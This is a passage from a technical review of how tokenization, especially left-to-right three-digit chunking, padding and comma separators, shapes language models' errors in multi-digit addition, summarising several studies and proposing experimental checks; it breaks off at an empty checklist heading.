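Different studies may also use "carry" for different things. Hugging Face uses it for additions that produce an extra token, such as 999 + 111 = 1110. An extra digit adds a token only when the operands' length is a multiple of three, since four-digit and five-digit numbers both take two tokens. (The L2R split of 1110 is 111|0 and the R2L split is 1|110, though a footnote in the post has them the wrong way round.)

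Even when both explanations predict errors on the same sums, the wrong digits provide some evidence about which is right. A model that dropped the final carry would answer 8302080 + 3529456 with 1831536, losing the leading 1. Misalignment predicts an answer of the right length with a wrong fourth digit. But an extra digit might make the whole calculation harder and cause mistakes anywhere, so a wrong fourth digit doesn't rule out the final carry as the cause. To separate the two explanations, the researcher has to split the same numbers differently. The R2L split keeps the final carry and removes the misalignment.

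### Adding zeros to change the alignment

Adding leading zeros can change the alignment without changing the tokenizer. With one zero in front of each operand, the L2R split becomes 083|020|80 + 035|294|56 = 118|315|36. The last tokens give 80 + 56 = 136, which leaves 36 and carries 1, then 020 + 294 + 1 = 315, and 083 + 035 = 118. Each answer token corresponds to one pair of operand tokens. The leftmost nonzero digits still carry, but the answer now has eight digits, the same as the padded operands.

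The researcher should add a zero to every problem, because adding it only to problems with a final carry would reveal the length of the answer. Adding it to every problem also reverses the prediction for sums without a final carry, as long as the model writes its answer without a leading zero.

| Format | With final carry | Without final carry |
|---|---|---|
| No added zero | 830\|208\|0 + 352\|945\|6 = 118\|315\|36 (misaligned) | 430\|208\|0 + 352\|945\|6 = 783\|153\|6 (aligned) |
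| One added zero | 083\|020\|80 + 035\|294\|56 = 118\|315\|36 (aligned) | 043\|020\|80 + 035\|294\|56 = 783\|153\|6 (misaligned) |

If misalignment causes the errors, the zero should help with sums that have a final carry and hurt those that don't. An unfamiliar format could lower accuracy on both kinds, but it would not by itself explain why accuracy rises on one and falls on the other. The researcher should check the raw output, because a model that writes 07831536 instead of 7831536 restores the alignment.

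There is good evidence that padding helps models trained on it. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) found that padding all numbers in the training data to the same length greatly improved multiplication. *Position Coupling* (2024) gives the answer one more digit than the operands, so that a final carry never changes its length. But better alignment may not be the only reason padding helps. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), padding improved three-digit addition in a small model, but so did putting dollar signs around each example, which doesn't change the lengths of the numbers.

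For a model already trained on ordinary numbers, the unfamiliar format may reduce accuracy more than the alignment improves it. *Number Cookbook* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on several number formats. On addition with five to eight digits, ordinary fine-tuning reached 65% accuracy. A version with padding, reversed digits, single-digit tokens and no positional encoding (the signal that marks each token's position) reached only 34%. Without padding, that version reached 35%, so the other changes probably caused most of the drop. Still, the result shows that a model can do badly in a new format even after training on it, and a model given padded numbers only in the prompt gets no such training.

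A drop in accuracy after padding is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Adding three zeros instead of one gives a useful comparison. The first operand becomes 000|830|208|0, which looks at least as unfamiliar but keeps the original boundaries because its length changes by a multiple of three. If one zero helps with final carries but three don't, alignment probably explains the improvement. The comparison is imperfect because three zeros also add a token to each operand.

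## Sorting observed errors by length, digit position and carry

After writing down the predictions, the researcher can collect a model's answers and sort the wrong ones. Bie and colleagues did this in February 2026, using one rule that detects shifted operands and another that detects mistakes at close carries. Both rules work on any model's answers, but they would miss most of the errors that token misalignment should cause.

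### Collecting and scoring the answers

Bie and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B to add 10,000 random pairs of numbers, 100 pairs for each length from 1 to 100 digits, and to give just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% for all six models as the numbers got longer, and most of them already made some errors at 20 digits. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, but it still made errors when it didn't run code or when it miscopied the result.

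To score a reply, they removed commas and took the run of digits closest to the correct sum by edit distance, the smallest number of digits one must insert, delete or change to turn one number into the other. This scoring is generous, since a reply that offers 1234 and then switches to 9999 counts as correct if 1234 is right. But "1 234" counts as wrong, because the space splits the number in two. Checking for such replies before reusing the method would keep formatting differences from being counted as arithmetic errors.

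Both operands always have the same length, so the results don't cover sums of numbers with different lengths, such as 8302080 + 352945. Bie and colleagues don't state how much the models reasoned before answering. A model that reasons can write the digits out separately and add those. Its errors then come from a calculation on different tokens from those in the question.

### Detecting a shifted operand

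Bie and colleagues call a shifted-operand error a misalignment error, but it is a different thing from token misalignment. They illustrate their rule with 555555 + 123456, whose correct sum is 679011:

1. Add one to ten zeros to the end of one operand. One zero after the second operand gives 1234560.
2. Add the numbers again: 555555 + 1234560 = 1790115.
3. Compare the first six digits of this total, 179011, with the first six digits of the model's answer. If they match, the answer counts as a shifted-operand error.

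(The table in the paper prints the shifted operand as 1243560, but the total it gives is the one for 1234560.)

The rule tries all 20 shifts, ten for each operand. It compares only the first six digits because a model that has made one mistake tends to make more later in the answer. A random answer would match about 0.002% of the time, since at most 20 of the roughly one million possible six-digit beginnings count as matches.

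The rule can't detect small shifts in very short sums, because the shifted total has fewer than six digits. Large shifts are hard to interpret. If a long operand moves seven or more places, the first six digits of the total are usually the first six digits of that operand. A model that starts copying an operand and then writes different digits would therefore count as having shifted it, since Bie and colleagues exclude only answers that equal an operand exactly. This miscounting probably has little effect on their main results, because the most common shifts were one or three places.

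### Detecting a mistake at a close carry

The second rule compares the answer with the correct sum from left to right and stops at the first wrong digit. If the two numbers differ in length, the rule first adds zeros to the front of the shorter one. The answer counts as a close-carry error if the first wrong digit is too large by 1 and the column to its right sums to 9, or too small by 1 and that column sums to 10.

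In 4627 + 1385 = 6012, the columns from right to left sum to 12, 11, 10 and 6, including carries. The answer 5012 is a close-carry error because its thousands digit is too small by 1 and the hundreds column sums to 10. The answer 6002 also misses a carry, since its tens digit is too small by 1, but it isn't a close-carry error because the units column sums to 12.

Only the first wrong digit counts, because a model writes from left to right and each digit can affect the ones after it. An answer of 5999 would therefore also count as a close-carry error.

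Chance matches are more common here than with shifted operands. About 19% of the columns in random sums are close carries, and a random wrong digit has roughly a one-in-nine chance of being off by 1 in the required direction, so a model whose first wrong digit was random would match the rule only about 2% of the time.

### What the two rules explain

| Model | Tokens for numbers | Errors explained | Most common shift |
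|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Chunks of three | 87.9% | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | Chunks of three | 77.5% | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | Chunks of three | 62.9% | Not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single digits | 92.4% | 1 place |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Single digits | 60.4% | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | Single digits | 55.6% | 1 place |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close-carry errors, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's were shifted operands. Across all models, 8,081 answers matched only the shifted-operand rule, 9,347 matched only the close-carry rule, and just 543 matched both. For sums of 40 to 80 digits, answers with close-carry errors usually differed from the correct sum in only a few digits, whereas a shifted operand tended to make most of the digits wrong.

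Some of the remaining errors were runaway answers, at least 50% longer than the correct sum. Others fit no category. Raju and Netrapalli show one on their conference slides, where a model answered 9627541239 + 2928938366 with 12556479065 instead of 12556479605. The first wrong digit is a 0 in place of a 6, too large a difference for a close carry, and no shift produces an answer that starts with 125564. The model seems to have swapped two adjacent digits. With an L2R split, those digits fall on either side of a token boundary (796|05), but the slides don't show which model gave the answer, so the boundary may have had nothing to do with the error.

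Errors from token misalignment would mostly end up in this unexplained group too. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, misalignment predicts a wrong fourth digit, which can be off by any amount and so will usually fail the close-carry rule. The rule also excludes 11821536, where that digit is too small by only 1, and 1831536, where the final carry is dropped. In both cases the column that should have produced the missing carry sums to 11. The 37% of GPT-5's errors that neither rule explains could therefore include many that depend on the token split, and a researcher should sort that group again by the position of the first wrong digit.

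### Sorting by position within the token

Bie and colleagues report how large the first wrong digit's error is and what the next column sums to, but not where the digit sits in its token. That position is easy to add for a model that uses L2R chunks. Digits 1, 4, 7 and so on are first in their tokens, digits 2, 5 and 8 are second, and digits 3, 6 and 9 are third.

If token boundaries don't affect carrying, each position should have about a third of the close-carry errors in long sums. A model that looks only one place ahead should have nearly all of them in the third position.

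Sorting close-carry errors by whether the column's two digits add up to 9 helps even with single-digit tokens. Looking one place ahead is risky only when they do. The other close carries come from digits that add up to 8 with an incoming carry, or to 10 without one. In random sums, just over half of all close carries (10 in 19) come from digits that add up to 9. If about half of a model's close-carry errors fall in these columns, the model is probably unreliable at all close carries, but if nearly all of them do, it is probably looking only one place ahead.

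### Whether carry errors are independent

If close carries fail independently with the same probability p, a sum with n of them comes out right with probability (1 − p)^n, and p also determines how often the first error should fall on each one. With p = 0.05 and 15 close carries, 46% of sums come out right. The first error falls on the first close carry in 5% of sums, on the second in 4.75%, and on the fifteenth in 2.4%.

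To test this, Bie and colleagues selected sums, typically about 75 digits long, with exactly 15 close carries. They kept only the sums that a model either answered correctly or got wrong at a close carry, and chose p to match the model's error rate on them. Choosing p this way guarantees the right overall accuracy, so the test is where the first errors fall. The predicted and observed positions were often close, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, consistent with their generally better accuracy on the final digits.

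A faulty rule, such as never carrying when a column sums to exactly 10, would produce a very different pattern. About half of all close carries come from columns that sum to 10, so half of the sums would go wrong at the first close carry and a quarter at the second. Only about one sum in 33,000 would come out right. The errors would also all be too small by 1, but Bie and colleagues found that both kinds of close-carry error were common. The models' errors look more like occasional slips in applying the correct rule.

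But independence across random sums doesn't prove that the slips are random. A rule that failed only for certain combinations of digits would produce much the same errors, because those combinations occur at random in the sums. A researcher could check by keeping the digits around one close carry fixed and changing the rest of the sum. If the same combinations keep failing, the model has a systematic weakness that the formula hides by averaging over all combinations.

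There is evidence that some carries are harder than others. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied small Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models and explained their errors with a quantity called carry potential. For a given digit, this is the digit sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the digit sum of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. Its whole-number part is the correct carry. In 147 + 251, the carry potential for the hundreds digit is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98, so nothing carries. In 147 + 255, it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so 1 carries. A slightly noisy internal estimate could give the wrong carry in either sum, but probably not in 147 + 293, where the carry potential is 1.40. Error rates were high when the carry potential was near a whole number and low when it was not.

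For two operands, a column is a close carry exactly when its carry potential is at least 0.9 and below 1.1. The noise account therefore explains the same errors as the close-carry rule but predicts more failures at a carry potential of 0.99 than at 0.91. Both model families use single-digit tokenization, so these carry errors don't require multi-digit tokens.

Carry potential explains multiplication errors less well than addition errors. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026, *Close enough?*) tested it on products of two-digit numbers with Qwen3.5-2B, and the predicted curve fitted worse than a flat line. Categories that work for addition need to be tested again before being used for another operation.

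### Accuracy by length, and the cycle of three

To examine the cycle in GPT-5's accuracy, Bie and colleagues grouped the lengths by their remainder after division by 3. Accuracy was clearly higher, especially for longer numbers, when the length was divisible by 3 and neither operand ended in a short token.

Bie and colleagues looked for the same cycle in other models by calculating the rate of shifted-operand errors at each length and applying a discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a series of numbers into regular waves. A pattern that repeats every three lengths produces a peak at a frequency of 1/3. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 had this peak, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B did not. Because they scaled every model's results to the same overall size, a peak shows how much of the variation follows the cycle, not how many errors the model makes.

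This cycle is easily confused with the effect of a length mismatch, where the answer has an extra digit. Sorting errors by both distinguishes them. The table uses lengths of 9, 10 and 11 digits with an L2R split.

| Operand length | Answer length | Short token in the operands | Short token in the answer | Answer aligned with the operands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | No | No | Yes |
| 9 | 10 | No | Yes | No |
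| 10 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 11 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 11 | 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 11 | 12 | Yes | No | No |

At every length, about 60% of random sums gain a digit, so misalignment can't create the cycle. GPT-5's cycle is therefore not evidence of token misalignment, and a model without a cycle could still be affected by it.

GPT-5's accuracy peaks at operand lengths that are multiples of three, which suggests that the errors come from short tokens in the operands rather than in the answer. If short tokens in the answer caused the errors, accuracy should peak at operand lengths like 11, where 60% of answers consist entirely of full tokens, compared with 40% at 9 digits and none at 10. This inference assumes that GPT-5 wrote its answers without commas.

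Bie and colleagues' data would be enough to fill in this table for each model. About 3,300 of the 10,000 sums have a length divisible by 3, and roughly 2,000 of those have an answer with an extra digit.

### How strong the link to tokenization is

In five of the six models, the most common shift was exactly one token wide, as tokenization predicts. But this is a correlation across only six models, which differ in many other ways. All three single-digit models come from Google, and the other three come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so anything else Google's models share, such as training data or the way they encode a token's position, could also explain the difference.

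Bolton and colleagues' multiplication results show that models can make very different errors even with the same tokenization. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time. For Gemma 4 E2B, which also uses single-digit tokens, the figure was 44.0%, about chance level.

GPT-5's three-digit cycle is better evidence because it appears within a single model, so differences between developers can't explain it. The difficulty of column addition can't explain it either, since 31 digits are barely harder to add than 30. The cycle could still have a cause other than tokens, most obviously the habit of writing large numbers in groups of three. Google's models were presumably trained on plenty of numbers in that format and show no cycle, but this argument again relies on comparing developers.

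Claude Opus 4.1 shows the same cycle. If it splits numbers from the right, as Claude 3 did, its short tokens come at the front of the number. That would suggest that short tokens cause errors at either end.

The single-digit models generally made more shifted-operand errors, so multi-digit tokens can't be the only cause. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help, and that mixing token lengths cancels part of the benefit. A 60-digit number has 20 three-digit tokens but 60 single-digit ones, so single-digit tokenization creates more opportunities for position errors. The evidence suggests that tokenization affects how far an operand shifts and at which lengths, but probably isn't the root cause.

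### Errors as imprecise attention

The small attention errors that Raju and Netrapalli proposed in January 2026 are a possible root cause. At each step of an addition, the model should attend to only a few digits, but irrelevant digits also contribute a little. A long number contains many copies of the same ten digits, and if the model doesn't use their positions properly, the errors add up in the same direction. The total error then grows in proportion to the length c, and the model writes a wrong digit once the error passes a threshold.

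Assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution, they derive this formula:

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function, γ is the incomplete gamma function, r is a noise rate, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. For q = 2 the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). Both q = 2 and r = 0.004 are close to the paper's fitted values for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 on addition. The table compares the curve for these values with independent close-carry errors, with p set at 17% so that they agree at 20 digits.

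| Digits | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise attention | 100% | 92% | 46% | 14% |
| Independent errors | 83% | 68% | 46% | 22% |

If attention is imprecise, accuracy should be near-perfect on short sums and then fall steeply as sums get longer. Raju and Netrapalli report that a formula with a constant error rate per token fits their data poorly. They looked at how accuracy changes with length, whereas Bie and colleagues looked at where errors fall in sums with the same number of close carries. Both results can hold, despite the apparent contradiction, if p is about the same throughout a sum but higher in longer sums. *The Shape of Addition* found more noise as numbers got longer, which supports a higher p in longer sums.

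The attention account would also explain why single-digit models shift operands more often, because they have more similar tokens to confuse. One of Raju and Netrapalli's experiments is consistent with this. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with a power of x that marked its place, then multiply the numbers as polynomials. Its accuracy rose above that of Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. The labels may have helped the model find the right digits, but the prompt also gave it a step-by-step method, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

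The formula's good fit is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it seems, because a version in which the small errors are unrelated, and so add up more slowly, fitted equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli preferred the first version because its values of q were easier to interpret. Their curve is also smooth, so it can't produce a cycle of three. DeepSeek R1 uses L2R chunks and could have such a cycle, which would appear as regular deviations from the curve. Their data are public, so a researcher could check for these deviations.

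### Results from later models

These findings describe models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models make far fewer addition errors when they reason first. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested several on October 31, 2026, with 20 sums at each length and reasoning set to high.

| Model | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
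| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 20 | 17 | 6 | 0 |

The first three models made no errors up to 100 digits, the whole range that Bie and colleagues covered. With 20 sums per length, a true error rate of up to about 14% could go unnoticed. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together made seven errors, and their wrong answers differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits. That range would fit a mixture of missed carries and shifted operands, but Mohsenvand didn't sort the errors, and seven are too few to show a pattern. The five lengths also can't reveal a cycle of three, because none of them leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

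Many of the other failures were replies that ran out of tokens rather than arithmetic errors, including eight of Gemini 4 Argon's 11 failures at 1,000 digits and 17 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 18. Unfinished replies need their own category, and leaving them out can bias the sample. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) limited some analyses of the open model Olmo-3 7B to four-digit sums because the final version often failed to finish six-digit ones.

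The reasoning setting can matter as much as the model. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested Gemini 3 on 44 number tasks with minimal and high reasoning. High reasoning raised accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0% on longer inputs but lowered it from 92.5% to 86.4% on shorter ones. These scores combine addition with many other tasks, so they don't show how addition errors change. The differences are still a good reason to record the setting with every result, and to turn reasoning off where possible when studying how a model adds without writing out steps.

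## Changing the split with separators in the prompt

To separate the effect of a final carry from that of token misalignment, a researcher has to give the model the same sum with the digits grouped differently. A closed model's API usually accepts text but not tokens, so the researcher has to change the grouping by changing the text.

Singh and Strouse changed the split in February 2024 by adding commas to the numbers. GPT-3.5's tokenizer splits 8302080 into 830|208|0 but 8,302,080 into 8|,|302|,|080. The sum is the same, but the digits are in R2L chunks. The models they tested are old, but the study is still a good template for testing closed systems. The method also works outside arithmetic. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) used separators to control how GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet split strings of letters in a counting task.

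### Design and main result

Singh and Strouse asked the models to add two numbers of seven to nine digits each, so that every operand took three tokens. They used ten random problems for each of the nine pairs of lengths, 90 in all. Each prompt began with one, two, four or eight worked examples with the same operand lengths and number format as the problem. They set the temperature to 0, so the model always chose its most likely token. The table shows the results with eight examples.

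| Model | Plain numbers (L2R) | Commas (R2L) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 version | 68 of 90 (75.6%) | 88 of 90 (97.8%) |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 76 of 90 (84.4%) | 89 of 90 (98.9%) |

With only one example in the prompt, GPT-3.5 got 68.5% of problems right with plain numbers and 95.6% with commas. Extra examples helped more with plain numbers, so Singh and Strouse used eight in most later tests to compare against the plain format at its best. With eight examples, changing the system prompt to tell the model it was an expert at maths made little difference.

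In a random set like this one, about 21 of the 90 answers should be longer than both operands. GPT-3.5 got 22 plain sums wrong. The match suggests that length mismatch causes most of the errors, but it could be a coincidence. Commas also change more than how digits are grouped.

### Familiar punctuation and extra computation

Large numbers in English text often have commas, so the model might do better with commas simply because the format is familiar. Singh and Strouse tested this by replacing the comma with a space, period, dollar sign or hash sign. Accuracy stayed close to the level with commas for all of them, even for numbers like 8#302#080, which must be very rare in ordinary text.

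Commas also add tokens, and each extra token gives the model another forward pass that it could use for useful work. Singh and Strouse tested this in two ways. One was to put separators at the L2R boundaries, as in 830,208,0. These prompts have the same number of tokens as the R2L prompts, but accuracy stayed low and often fell below the level for plain numbers. However, 830,208,0 looks like a mistake, and in some replies the model added zeros to the end of such numbers, so the strange format may have caused part of the drop.

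The other control left the numbers plain and put one or two spaces around the plus and equals signs. This lengthened the prompt from 195 tokens to 213 with one space and 240 with two, close to the 247 tokens of the comma version, but accuracy did not recover. The spaces all come before the answer, so this control does not test the extra forward passes that commas give the model between the chunks of its answer. The first control already covers those passes.

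The most informative comparison is between 8#302#080 (R2L) and 830#208#0 (L2R). Both have the same digits, unusual symbol and number of tokens, but only the R2L version did well. Besides the chunks, the versions differ in what the hash signs mark. In the R2L version they always mark the thousands and millions, while in the L2R version the places they mark depend on the length of the number. The model might use the signs to identify place value, or benefit from groups that end in familiar places.

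### Errors when the answer gains a digit

To find out where the errors occur, Singh and Strouse wrote 1,300 more problems, 100 for each of 13 combinations of operand and answer lengths. Four of these combinations have a length mismatch.

| Split | Problems | Correct | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2R, length mismatch | 400 | 33 (8.25%) | Fourth digit wrong by any amount |
| L2R, length match | 900 | 844 (93.8%) | Last digit of a token off by 1 |
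| R2L, all problems | 1,300 | 1,275 (98.1%) | Last digit of a token off by 1 |

Nearly all of the benefit from commas comes from sums with a length mismatch, where the answer gains a digit. This makes the remaining explanations much less likely, because if commas helped by being familiar, adding computation or acting as landmarks, they should help about equally with or without a mismatch.

The final carry can't explain the result on its own either, because the R2L version still has it. Even if all 25 R2L errors came from sums with a length mismatch, the model would have solved 375 of those 400 sums, compared with 33 in the plain format.

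The position of the errors also fits token misalignment. Of the 367 wrong answers to plain sums with a length mismatch, two were invalid or had the wrong length. In all of the other 365, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong, sometimes along with the fifth, sixth or seventh. The fourth digit is vulnerable because the first answer token can hold only three of the four digits in the sum of the first chunks.

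Singh and Strouse found no trend in accuracy with the number of carries. For the L2R split, they left out the sums with a length mismatch, where most answers were wrong. This is good evidence against the idea that every carry is hard, but it can't rule out a small effect, since accuracy on the remaining sums was close to 100%. They also didn't separately count close carries, which cause errors in newer models.

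Carries seem to matter at token boundaries. Of the 25 R2L errors, 24 were off by 1, and all 24 were in the last digit of an answer token, which depends on a carry from the next chunk. In plain sums with a length match, 53 of the 56 errors were off by 1, and 51 of those were in the last digit of a token.

A model that looked only one place ahead would also make errors at these positions, but it would make more than GPT-3.5 did. In the R2L problems, each answer has two boundaries where a carry may arrive. At each boundary, the two digits in the next column sum to 9 in 10% of cases, and the model would guess wrong in half of those cases. It would therefore get about 10% of the sums wrong. GPT-3.5 got only 1.9% wrong, so it must usually take more than one column into account.

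Singh and Strouse also considered whether the model was replacing correct tokens with more common ones. They had no access to the training data, so they estimated each token's frequency from the order in which BPE added it to the vocabulary. In 56% of the L2R errors, the wrong token was more common than the correct one, against 50% by chance. When the fourth digit was wrong, the model chose the most common of the ten possible tokens about 16% of the time, against 10% by chance. Frequency may have influenced some answers, but it can't explain why the errors always start at the fourth digit.

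### A systematic calculation with one digit missing

Singh and Strouse took the regularity of these errors as a sign of an underlying algorithm. They also looked at the probabilities GPT-3.5 assigned to its answer tokens, which give more evidence about what kind of algorithm it could be.

They measured the model's uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. The API returned only the five most likely tokens, so they calculated a lower bound:

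H ≥ −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₅ ln p₅) − (1 − p₁ − … − p₅) ln p₅

Here p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities of the five tokens. The last term uses p₅ as the probability of every other token. None of those tokens can be more likely than the fifth, so the true entropy is at least this high.

In sums with a length mismatch, the entropy was about 2.07 when the answer was wrong and 2.06 when it was right. A uniform guess among ten digits has an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30, so the model was almost as uncertain as if it were guessing, even when its answer was right. Its 8.25% accuracy is also consistent with the 10% expected from guessing.

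The off-by-1 errors look very different. Their entropy was about 0.45, which corresponds to one token getting about 83% of the probability and another 17%. In the plain sums with a length match, the correct token was always the second most probable. In these cases, the probability was split between two neighbouring numbers, as uncertainty about a carry would produce.

This difference helps rule out a faulty carry as the cause of the fourth-digit errors. If the carry were the only source of uncertainty, there would be two possible digits, and the entropy could not exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

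Singh and Strouse suggest that the model gets the last two digits of the second token right and guesses the first digit. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the second token is 315, so the model would be choosing among 015, 115, 215 and so on up to 915. The 15 comes from the second pair of chunks, and the 3 is left over from the first pair. This would happen if the model added the chunks correctly in pairs but could not access the leftover digit when it wrote the second token.

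The model seems to have had some weak information about the missing digit when it guessed. When it was wrong, the correct token was among its five most likely choices in 49.6% of cases. Chance would give 44%, because the first choice is wrong and the other four choices cover four of the nine remaining tokens. Errors of 1 were also slightly more common than larger ones.

The evidence therefore supports Singh and Strouse's argument that the model calculates systematically, but it doesn't support a particular wrong rule. Misalignment predicts which problems the model will miss and where the wrong digit will be. It doesn't predict the wrong digit itself, which is close to random, so it doesn't meet Brown and VanLehn's stricter standard. We also can't tell from the probabilities whether the model never computed the correct digit or computed it and failed to use it later.

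### Letting the model rewrite the problem

Singh and Strouse next tested whether GPT-3.5 could overcome the problem by adding the commas itself. They gave it sums without commas, along with worked examples that repeated the sum with commas before giving the answer, also with commas. Accuracy was nearly as high as when they supplied the commas themselves. Accuracy rose with the number of examples because the model followed the format more consistently.

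GPT-3.5 could therefore copy digits from one split to the other and then add them correctly. It had a workable method for adding seven- to nine-digit numbers, including carries, but didn't apply it successfully to the plain version in a single pass.

To test whether the improvement came only from writing the answer in R2L chunks, Singh and Strouse had the model answer with commas without repeating the sum first. This helped much less. That result is expected if misalignment causes the errors, because the answer chunks still end at different place values from the operand chunks, as in 830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 11|,|831|,|536.

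The control should also misalign some sums that were aligned. The plain sum 4302080 + 3529456 = 7831536 is aligned, but becomes misaligned when the model writes the answer as 7,831,536. If misalignment is the cause, answering with commas should therefore lower accuracy on plain sums with a length match, except when both operands have nine digits. Researchers who repeat this control should report the two kinds of sum separately.

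Baeumel and colleagues found that accuracy in small networks trained from scratch depended mainly on how the answer was split and hardly at all on how the question was split. This is compatible with the GPT-3.5 result because they trained a separate network on each combination of splits, so each network could learn to handle its own combination, whereas GPT-3.5 had already learned to add with one tokenizer before it was given the mixed format in a prompt.

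In the reverse condition, Singh and Strouse gave the model sums with commas and examples of answers in the L2R format. Accuracy fell as they added examples. With one example, the model followed the requested format only 13.3% of the time and usually kept its R2L commas. With eight, it followed the format 98.9% of the time. Checking the output shows that the scores with one example are weak evidence about the L2R format, because the model rarely used it.

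### Later versions of GPT and other models

The effect varied among later OpenAI models. Singh and Strouse found it just as strong in the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. It was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 than in the March version, but stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, released as a preview that November. Length mismatch was still the main reason for the lower accuracy on plain numbers.

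Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models are better at overcoming the effect, and that it returned in GPT-4 Turbo because that model is smaller than GPT-4. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, and their training may have differed in other ways.

Buckley ran a similar comma test in July 2024. Commas raised accuracy from 35.3% to 85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 89.7% to 96.3% for GPT-4o. Claude 2.1 gained the most, from 0.3% to 72.7%. It used plain BPE, so the commas made its irregular splits more regular. Its gain therefore isn't evidence about L2R misalignment in particular.

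There is less evidence for newer models. GPT-5 still splits numbers into chunks from left to right, but Bie and colleagues tested it only on plain numbers, so their results don't show whether commas would still help.

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer that splits 1234567 into 1|234|567, and cites Singh and Strouse as evidence that such a split improves arithmetic. Singh and Strouse's experiments support a narrower conclusion, that models trained on L2R chunks added better when the prompt put numbers into R2L chunks. They wrote that the best test would be to train the same model on the same data with different ways of splitting numbers.

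### How much the format alone matters

In a model that tokenizes each digit separately, adding commas to a number changes its format but not how its digits are grouped into tokens. Testing such a model with and without commas can therefore isolate the effect of format.

*1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt et al., 2026) tested nine models on 336 problems in six number formats. The problems covered all four basic operations, with whole numbers and decimals of up to eight digits. Some models did at least as well with the US format (922,436.38) as with plain numbers. The other formats were harder. We can calculate how the odds of a correct answer (the ratio of right to wrong answers) compare with those for the US format from the coefficients of a regression that accounts for the operation, the prompt and differences between models.

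| Format | Odds compared with 922,436.38 |
|---|---|
| 922 436.38 | 0.37 |
| 922'436,38 | 0.28 |
| 9,22,436.38 | 0.26 |
| 922 436,38 | 0.23 |
| 922.436,38 | 0.10 |

If a model got 90% of problems right in the US format, a value of 0.10 would mean an accuracy of about 47% in the last format. Yet for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the digit groups (922, 436 and 38) are the same in every row except 9,22,436.38. Most of these differences must therefore come from the punctuation, not the digit grouping. Part of the difficulty may be ambiguity, since 4.359 means 4,359 in one convention and a little over four in another.

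This seems to conflict with the finding that a period worked about as well as a comma in GPT-3.5. The worked examples probably explain the difference. Singh and Strouse gave eight examples in the same format and used only whole numbers, so a period could not be a decimal point. Reddy and colleagues found that two examples multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 5.4. Without examples, a separator test may mostly measure how well the model parses the format.

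Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only large model in the study that tokenized numbers as single digits, and its accuracy was consistently low when the numbers contained separators. Reddy and colleagues suggest that splitting numbers into so many tokens may contribute to the low accuracy. But the model also receives plain numbers as single digits, so single-digit tokenization can't by itself explain why separators lower accuracy. Among the smaller models, Qwen3 4B also uses single digits, and at its best it did about as well as the large models.

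These results count against the idea that commas make arithmetic easier for every model. They don't precisely measure how format affects addition, because the problems mix four operations and Reddy and colleagues did not control answer length. A closer comparison would test a single-digit model on the same sums that Singh and Strouse used. If commas helped it too, and mainly when the answer had more digits than either addend, misalignment could not fully explain GPT-3.5's results.

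Other studies confirm that an unfamiliar format can cancel any benefit from a better split. According to MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, GPT-3 failed completely at adding comma-delimited numbers when given a few worked examples, but improved when the examples included the intermediate steps. In the post-training study of Olmo-3 7B, Dalton put a vertical bar between the digits of the operands. Accuracy fell in all three versions of the model, from 85.9% to 56.3% in the final one.

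That drop does not show that single digits are harder for Olmo-3 to add. The bars changed only the question, so the question and answer were split differently. The plain and separated conditions also used different problems. The plain set included a group of sums with long chains of carries, on which the models were unusually accurate, while the separated set was a random sample. Using the same problems in both conditions would have removed that difference.

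### A checklist for the separator test

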